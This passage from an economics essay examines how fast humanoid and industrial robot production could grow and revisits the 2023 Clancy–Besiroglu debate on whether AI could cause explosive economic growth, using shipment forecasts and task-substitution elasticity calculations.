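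Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, but installations are growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 percent a year. China accounted for 59 percent of installations in 2025. The federation also reports that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, 24 percent more than in 2024.

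If humanoid shipments in the fourth quarter match the third, Counterpoint's total for 2026 will be about 54,000. Reaching 10 million a year would then take seven and a half doublings. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. At that pace, reaching 10 million would take 15 years. If shipments kept growing fourfold a year, it would take less than four years.

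Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots in 2030 if demand rose extremely fast. Based on Counterpoint's count, production would have to grow three- to fourfold every year until then. It is growing that fast now, but from a very low level, and most of the robots go to uses that do little to relieve a physical bottleneck.

Farm machinery also spread quickly once it worked. The McCormick family's reaper sales doubled about every two years between 1843 and 1859, a growth rate similar to that of solar panels. So AI may save more time by making robots useful sooner than by helping factories produce them faster.

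### What has changed since 2023?

Many of these disagreements already came up in *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who was then at the research group Epoch. They considered AI that could do most or all human tasks, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent once such AI exists, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. Clancy suggested meeting again when GDP per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

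Clancy expected AI to take over tasks slowly because of "a billion little bottlenecks", such as missing data, scarce materials, slow experiments and licensing rules. Besiroglu expected most of the automation to happen within a few decades around the middle of the century. AI has advanced faster at cognitive work than even Besiroglu expected. Binder reports that by August 2026, AI had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

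The evidence on physical work has changed less. Clancy thought a robot might have to learn a job as slowly as a human apprentice, because the data would arrive at that pace. Robots can now learn partly from videos of people, which somewhat supports Besiroglu's view. But Clancy also warned that capable robots were "not a given", and most physical jobs still lack them.

Besiroglu and Clancy also disagreed about whether AI could speed up slow experiments. Besiroglu suggested launching tens or hundreds of rockets at almost the same time instead of one a year, and replacing some tests with simulations. Clancy called such replies speculative. Later evidence doesn't settle the question, because progress in mathematics and programming requires few physical experiments.

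Later research favors Clancy's view of how strong bottlenecks are. Besiroglu argued that output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if AI could never do 25 percent of tasks, but Jones and Tonetti's formula gives much smaller gains. If the remaining tasks make up a quarter of costs and the displaced workers do no other work, unlimited output from the automated tasks multiplies total output by only 1.8 at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, or by 4 at 0.5. If all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the multiples are about 7 and 16.

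The difference between these cases is large enough to determine whether growth takes off. With an elasticity of 0.3, a 1.8-fold gain over ten years adds about 6 percentage points a year to growth, while a 7-fold gain adds more than 20. AI could therefore speed up growth a great deal by teaching former office workers to do physical jobs, even if robots still couldn't do those jobs.
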